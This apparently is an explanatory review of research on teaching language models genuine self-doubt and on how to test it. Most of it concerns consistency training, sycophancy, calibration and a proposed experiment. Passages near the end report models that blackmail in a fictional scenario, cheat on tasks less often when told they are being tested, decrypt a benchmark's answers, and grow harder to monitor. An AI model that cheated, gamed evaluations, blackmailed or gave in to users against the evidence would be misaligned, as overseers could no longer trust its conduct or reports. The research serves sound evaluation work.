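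### Training against one bias and testing others

A habit of doubt would be more useful if training against one bias also reduced others. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, tested this on GPT-3.5:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question and writes out its reasoning.
2. The researchers add a sentence to the question in which the user suggests a randomly chosen answer.
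3. They train the model to give its original reasoning and answer in reply to the altered question.

The method needs no answer key because the target is the model's own unprompted answer. Chua and colleagues trained against this one bias and tested nine on new sets of questions. The table shows six of the nine. For most, the figure is how much more often, in percentage points, the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt favoured it. For "Are you sure?" and the order of options, the figure is the percentage of answers that changed. The control model was trained on its own answers to unaltered questions.

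| Source of bias | Before | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Model must explain a planted wrong answer | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Prompt includes a wrongly answered example | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Prompt includes an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of the options | 51 | 48 | 49 |

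Across the eight untrained biases, the average fell 37 percent, from 43 to 27, compared with 12 percent for the control. Varied training helped, as it does with people. When training used only one wording of the user's suggestion, the average fell 20 percent.

The planted-answer test comes closest to measuring whether a model defends its first explanation, and its result improved only modestly. The "Are you sure?" test started from right answers, so a model that never changed its mind would have scored perfectly. That test roughly measures how often a model abandons a right answer, but it doesn't measure how often a model corrects a wrong one.

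In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues applied the method to newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also trained a model's activations, rather than its words, to match those it has without the user's suggestion. Both versions made models less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer on questions outside the training set. With the activation method, the smallest model resisted the suggestion 64 percent of the time, up from 49 percent.

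Consistency training has a basic limit as a way to teach self-doubt, because it trains the model to keep the answer it would have given anyway. This helps if that first answer is right but reinforces the mistake if it is wrong. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that the method strengthens existing good behaviour without teaching new good behaviour, and that a model might learn to ignore too much.

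An experiment by Shapira and colleagues suggests that training a model not to give in to users can also make it less likely to revise its answer for a good reason. When they removed the weights that contributed most to giving in, the model also became less likely to revise its answer in response to a credible source, although its ability to learn arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt was essentially unchanged. The two behaviors apparently depend on some of the same weights.

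Prompting is not a dependable alternative to training. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) found that no prompt-based method worked consistently across models, tasks and social groups. One method, which first replaced gendered details with neutral placeholders, cut the average gender bias of Llama 3 8B from 27.8 to 5.7 percent, and the correlation between the model's biases before and after prompting fell to 0.69. In three other models, the correlation stayed between 0.88 and 0.95. Asking Llama 3 8B to reflect on its answers made its bias slightly worse. The study covered older models and social biases, so it is mainly a reason not to assume that a prompt that works on one model will work on another.

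### Pressure towards confident and agreeable answers

Ordinary training can unintentionally make models overconfident. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, found that the later stages of training or fine-tuning added little accuracy but substantially increased calibration error. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) measured the confidence that models state in words. In one case, standard fine-tuning worsened the Brier score by 14.7 points, while a gentler method worsened it by 9.1. Neither study began with a model specially trained to be calibrated, so neither shows how well the effects of such training would survive later training.

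Training for approval can also push a model to give up correct answers. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which base models rarely gave up a correct answer when challenged without a reason, but post-trained models did. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the increase in sycophantic agreement in one model to training on pairs of better and worse replies. Training it to imitate only the better replies produced less than half the increase. Filtering out as many as 60,000 pairs had little effect, so a developer may not be able to protect a model by removing a few bad examples.

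Rewards for speed or brevity could remove useful checks, though direct measurements are lacking. Under the accuracy formula, with a repair rate of 0.3 and a break rate of 0.01, checking every answer raises accuracy by 0.052 for a model that starts at 80 percent but only 0.0055 for one that starts at 95 percent. If the reward is 1 for a right answer, minus 0.01 for the extra text of each check, training favours checking in the first model and skipping it in the second, even though checking would still make the second model more accurate.

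A model whose confidence was lower on its wrong answers could avoid this problem. If all of the second model's errors fell within the tenth of its answers with the lowest confidence, checking only those would raise accuracy by 0.0145 and incur an average penalty of 0.001 per question, so the reward would favour keeping the habit.

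## How to test whether training produced revision or only hedging

Most of the studies so far tested only part of the question. Jhaveri and colleagues counted the games a model solved but not the right answers it abandoned. Damani and colleagues measured confidence but gave the model no chance to change its answer. Boppana and colleagues compared a model's words with its internal answer but did not train it to doubt. The experiment proposed below combines their methods. Nobody appears to have run it as a whole, so the results described here are predictions.

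### Five versions of one model

The experiment compares five versions of the same model:

- the original model with an ordinary prompt;
- the original model with a debiasing instruction, such as Think-in-Opposites, in its prompt;
- a model fine-tuned on its own solutions, with sentences of doubt added but the conclusions unchanged;
- a model fine-tuned on real revisions, in which a check either overturns the first explanation or supports it;
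- a model fine-tuned on neutral text of equal length, such as its own solutions with extra description.

The neutral version shows how much of any change comes from further training or longer replies. The examples of real revision need to include right explanations that the model checks and keeps, because Kumar and colleagues found that training only on successful changes made a model change even more right answers to wrong ones.

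Longer reflections in the training text can also improve a model without teaching it to revise. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) cut off model-written solutions to maths problems after between one and six stated answers. They fine-tuned two small models on training sets of equal total length made from these solutions. The models trained on the most reflection were 4.05 percentage points more accurate than those trained on the least. First answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and later corrections for only 0.3. The examples mostly showed a correct answer being confirmed repeatedly, so the models had little chance to learn to correct mistakes. Anyone who scored only final answers would have credited the whole gain to the models' reflection after their first answers.

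Each version of the model should review two sets of first explanations, its own and a common set written by the original model. The common set gives every version the same mistakes to find. Each version's own set is also necessary because Kumar and colleagues' model learned to correct old mistakes without getting better at correcting its current ones.

### Right and wrong explanations, with and without evidence

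Half the cases should contain decisive evidence, which fits the true explanation but not its rivals. The coding agent that blames missing permission, for example, could try to create the folder without sudo. In the other half, the agent can't run that command and has only an error message that fits both explanations. Both halves should include right and wrong first explanations.

The model should choose its own tests without being told which explanations are wrong. The table shows what each result of training would look like, compared with the version of the model trained on neutral text.

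| Measure | Real revision | Performative hedging | Indiscriminate doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair rate | Higher, mainly where decisive evidence is available | About the same | Higher, with or without the evidence |
| Break rate | No higher | About the same | Higher |
| Choice of tests | More tests that could separate the explanation from a rival | The same tests, or more tests that it could not fail | More tests, but no better chosen |
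| Hedging | More common on wrong explanations than on right ones | About equally common on both | About equally common on both |
| Belief read by a probe | Changes when the evidence contradicts the explanation | Stays firm while the text expresses doubt | Weakens whatever the evidence |
| Deleting the doubt | Fewer repairs | No change | Fewer repairs and fewer breaks |

When decisive evidence is missing, even a model that revises well can't tell which of its explanations are right. It should express doubt about right and wrong ones alike, and usually keep the more likely explanation. So if a model hedges equally often on right and wrong explanations, this suggests it is only hedging if it could have found out which were right.

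### Two models and 1,000 cases

Suppose two trained models each review 1,000 first explanations, of which 600 are right. Model A hedges on 70 percent of all the explanations, corrects 4 percent of the wrong ones, and makes 3 percent of the right ones wrong. Model B hedges on 60 percent of the wrong explanations and 20 percent of the right ones. It corrects 30 percent of the wrong ones and makes 5 percent of the right ones wrong.

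| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges on wrong explanations | 280 of 400 | 240 of 400 |
| Hedges on right explanations | 420 of 600 | 120 of 600 |
| Repairs | 16 | 120 |
| Breaks | 18 | 30 |
| Net change | −2 | +90 |
| Right explanations after review | 598 | 690 |

Model A sounds more skeptical because it hedges on 700 cases, while Model B hedges on only 360. But Model A's hedges don't help a reader identify its wrong explanations, since 40 percent are wrong both when it hedges (280 of 700) and when it doesn't (120 of 300). Model B's explanations are wrong 67 percent of the time when it hedges and 25 percent when it doesn't.

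Model A's net loss of two could easily be chance, since its 34 changes split almost evenly between repairs and breaks. Model B's 120 repairs against 30 breaks can't plausibly be chance. Model B's break rate is higher, at 5 percent against 3, but that difference is not statistically significant with 600 right explanations per model. Measuring small break rates takes many more cases, and these rates matter most for models that are usually right.

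A model can raise its repair rate just by changing its answers, so the experiment also needs fresh attempts as a control. It should count changes from one wrong explanation to another separately. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) goes further and tests whether a revised answer fails in the same way as the original.

Even Model B's net gain doesn't show that it revised because of evidence. If 110 of its 120 repairs came from the half of the cases with decisive evidence, it probably did. If 60 came from each half, it may just have benefited from more time to think.

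### Tests, hedges and probes

Gogleva and colleagues measured the share of tests that could separate an explanation from a rival. This is better than counting the tests that contradict the explanation. A test that fits an explanation can also refute it, so a simple count would repeat a problem with Wason's ratio. In real software, though, researchers would have to judge which rivals were plausible. The share also doesn't show whether the model used the results, and the agent that blamed G008 didn't use them.

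A model may hedge more on wrong explanations only because it hedges more on difficult questions, which produce more errors. For example, a model that hedged on every long problem could show this pattern even if its hedging didn't depend on whether each explanation was right. To rule this out, researchers can sample several first explanations for the same question and check whether the model hedges more on the wrong ones.

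A probe can measure something other than the model's confidence in its answer. It might compute the answer itself, which Boppana and colleagues' control with random answers would reveal. It might also detect words of doubt. In the model trained on hedged wording, such a probe would show falling confidence whenever the model wrote "I may be wrong", so empty hedging would look like real doubt. Researchers should therefore train the probe on text without such words and test it on cases where the model holds a firm belief but words it doubtfully. Fine-tuning can also change how a model represents its answer, so each version needs its own probe. Researchers can get a second measurement without a probe by making the model answer immediately, both before and after the passage of doubt.

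### Deleting the doubt

Researchers can test whether a passage of doubt affects the conclusion by deleting or altering it. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested individual steps of mathematical reasoning this way. They stopped a model just after a step, made it answer, and recorded the probability of its original final answer. They then slightly altered the numbers in the step and measured the probability again.

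They made this comparison twice, once with the earlier reasoning intact and once with altered numbers in the earlier reasoning too. If N and S are the two changes in probability, the step's score is

True-Thinking Score = (|N| + |S|) / 2.

Suppose altering a step lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.94 when the earlier reasoning is intact, and from 0.60 to 0.20 when it is not. The score is (0.01 + 0.40)/2, or about 0.2. The first comparison alone would make the step look useless, because the earlier reasoning already supports the answer.

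On a set of competition maths problems, more than 30 percent of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a large open model, scored 0.005 or less, including some self-checks. When the researchers altered the numbers before one correct self-check, the model ignored the check and gave a wrong answer.

A sentence such as "I may be wrong about the permissions" has no numbers to alter, so the experiment would use deletion:

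1. Take a reply in which the model doubts its explanation, and cut it off just before the doubt.
2. Have the model continue many times from there, and keep the continuations that contain no similar doubt.
3. Have it continue equally often from just after the doubt.
4. Compare how often the two groups of continuations replace the explanation.

The doubt probably matters if the model replaces its explanation in 80 percent of continuations that include the doubt and 30 percent of those that don't, but probably doesn't if both figures are 4 percent.

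When a test replaces a reasoning step, the model has to write a new continuation because the old one may already contain the conclusion. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tests for this problem by removing the sentence that states the final answer from the end of a chain of reasoning. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) replaces a step and has the model regenerate everything after it several times, but for only ten questions.

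Deleting an expression of doubt can still miss its effect. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that changing or removing one step rarely mattered, and attributed this to repetition elsewhere in the reasoning. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found that models often write a deleted idea again later. They measure a sentence's resilience by the number of interventions needed to keep its content from returning. Using only continuations that express no doubt avoids this problem, but it may also select runs in which the model had less reason to doubt.

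Inserting expressions of doubt into a model's reasoning is a weaker test than deleting them. Macar and colleagues added sentences to the reasoning of models that were about to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario. Handwritten sentences, including expressions of doubt, hardly changed how often the models went on to blackmail. Sentences the model itself had produced at that point changed the outcome much more. A model might therefore ignore "I may be wrong" when a researcher inserts it but still respond to it when the model wrote it.

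Editing a model's written reasoning can also exaggerate how much its answer depends on that reasoning. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) had small models follow chains of invented facts and write down each link. When they replaced a link in Qwen3-4B's text, the final answer changed to match in 88.2 percent of cases. When they left the text alone and replaced only the activations at that link, the answer changed to match in 76.9 percent. The gap was 20 points on the shortest chains and about 7 on the longest. A model may reread the edited text and follow it, even if it would otherwise have reached its answer another way. Replacing activations at random positions produced the expected change only 11.3 percent of the time, so most of the links did matter.

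Deletion also can't distinguish a genuine check that supports the first explanation from an empty hedge, because deleting either changes nothing. At least 210 of Model B's 360 hedges left the explanation in place, and some of these may have accompanied useful checks. Researchers can tell genuine checks from empty hedges by altering the result of the check. For example, if the agent tries to create the folder without sudo and fails, they can change the failure to a success. An agent that was really testing its explanation should then drop it, while one that was only hedging will keep it.

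Some models may not need to write down their doubt. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The previous limit was about six minutes. If such a model also does a check internally, deleting the written check might change nothing, so for strong models, a deletion that has no effect shows only that the words were unnecessary.

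### Measuring entrenchment without an answer key

Repair and break rates require researchers to know which explanations are right. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, propose a measure for questions where nobody knows the answer yet. It relies on a property of rational belief. If someone can predict that further thought will make them more confident, they should be more confident already. Let b₀ be the probability a model gives a statement before reasoning, and Δb the change after reasoning. Over many questions with the same starting belief p, the average change should be zero:

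E[Δb | b₀ = p] = 0.

A sequence of beliefs with this property is called a martingale. The Martingale Score, M, is the slope of the straight line that best predicts the change from the starting belief:

M = Σ(Δbᵢ − mean of Δb)(b₀ᵢ − mean of b₀) / Σ(b₀ᵢ − mean of b₀)².

Suppose a model starts at 0.2 on half of its questions and at 0.8 on the others, and reasoning moves these beliefs to 0.15 and 0.85 on average. The average changes are −0.05 and +0.05, which differ by 0.10, while the starting beliefs differ by 0.60, so M is 0.10/0.60, or about 0.17. A positive M means reasoning tends to push the model further in the direction it already favoured, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

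Researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on forecasts of real events, contested opinions from an online forum, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt had a positive score, which indicates entrenchment. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. These scores cover a single step, so the effect can build up over a long chain of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 was the least entrenched, and having two copies of a model debate each other reduced entrenchment.

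One of the prompts told the model to "Always consider the possibility that you may be wrong". Across all the tests, the average score was 0.072 with this prompt and 0.075 with no special prompt, not a significant difference. He et al. report that the prompt reduced entrenchment in forecasting but not in the other two subjects. Even in forecasting, when the models reasoned step by step, the score fell for three models and rose for the other three.

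Higher scores were associated with less accurate forecasts, which suggests that the score measures something harmful. The association did not hold for decisions about papers, perhaps because acceptance is a noisy measure of quality.

A score of zero doesn't prove good reasoning, though, because a model that never changes its belief also scores zero. Every Δb is zero, so performative hedging can look ideal. A model that always moves halfway towards 50 percent scores −0.5 whatever the evidence, so minimizing the score would reward indiscriminate doubt. A positive score can be harmless if the model starts out underconfident. If statements it first rates at 60 percent are true 90 percent of the time, careful reasoning should raise its confidence.

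He and colleagues had another model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and estimate the probability after each step, rather than measuring the models' internal beliefs. Adding words of doubt could therefore improve the score without changing the model's conclusion. For the combined experiment, a safer measure of belief would be the probability the model gives each answer when researchers stop it and make it answer. The score would then be most useful on questions without a known answer, with the repair and break rates used for the others.

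### Hiding the purpose of the test

The racing case caught students by surprise because nothing connected it to their training. This kind of test is harder to run on models, because they may recognize that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In one test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected.

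A model's noticing a test matters only if it changes what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits, in which a judging model linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts from Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic published little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

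Telling a model that it is being tested can sometimes change its behaviour a lot. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempted models to cheat, saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34 to 7 percent, while for Fable 5.1 it fell only from 57 to 53 percent. This was a quick experiment on one task, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

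Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that telling an agent only that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its results. Describing the evaluation's purpose shifted them strongly, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects. The line peralice added mentioned behaviour, so it may also have revealed the purpose. A model that guesses researchers are looking for self-doubt might express more of it, or run checks it would skip in ordinary work.

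The cases should therefore look like ordinary tasks and contain no request to review an answer. The model may still recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes instances in which the model identified an ordinary web research benchmark and decrypted its answers. Researchers can use new cases, and they can measure the effect of awareness by adding a line to some cases that states the purpose of the test. If that line changes the repair or break rate, results from cases where the model guessed the purpose are a poor guide to its normal behaviour.

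Another way to check for self-doubt is to look at real tasks in which later evidence settled whether the model's first explanation was right. All six models that Hsu and Arnesen studied did worse on safety evaluations than on similar decisions in production, so a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Real tasks would provide fewer cases, mostly ones where somebody eventually found the cause.

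### Testing again

To measure retention, all the fine-tuned versions should go through the same unrelated training, such as ordinary instructions for one set of copies and reinforcement learning on programming for another. Researchers should repeat the measurements at several points during this training, since a disposition can weaken and partly recover. If G is the net gain of the version trained on revisions and C that of the version trained on neutral text, retention is

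(G after − C after) / (G before − C before).

Suppose the revision-trained version gains 90 cases before the further training and 50 after it, while the neutral version gains 0 and then 10. Subtracting the neutral version's gains leaves 90 before and 40 after, so retention is 40/90, or 44 percent. The subtraction is needed because the further training might improve review in every version. All the versions should review the same stored explanations, because otherwise a change in first-answer accuracy would alter the gain even if the repair and break rates stayed the same. The researchers should report hedging separately, since a model might keep expressing doubt after it has stopped making repairs.

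A test of far transfer should use a domain that differs from the training tasks in more than subject. A model trained on software faults could investigate why a company's sales fell, using incomplete records and without being prompted to propose a test after each guess. The result will also depend on how often the model's first explanations are right in the new domain. Model B, which repairs 30 percent of wrong explanations and breaks 5 percent of right ones, gains accuracy only where fewer than about 86 percent of its first explanations are right. If it kept the same rates in a domain where 900 of 1,000 were right, it would repair 30 explanations and break 45, so review would make it less accurate even though the habit had transferred fully.
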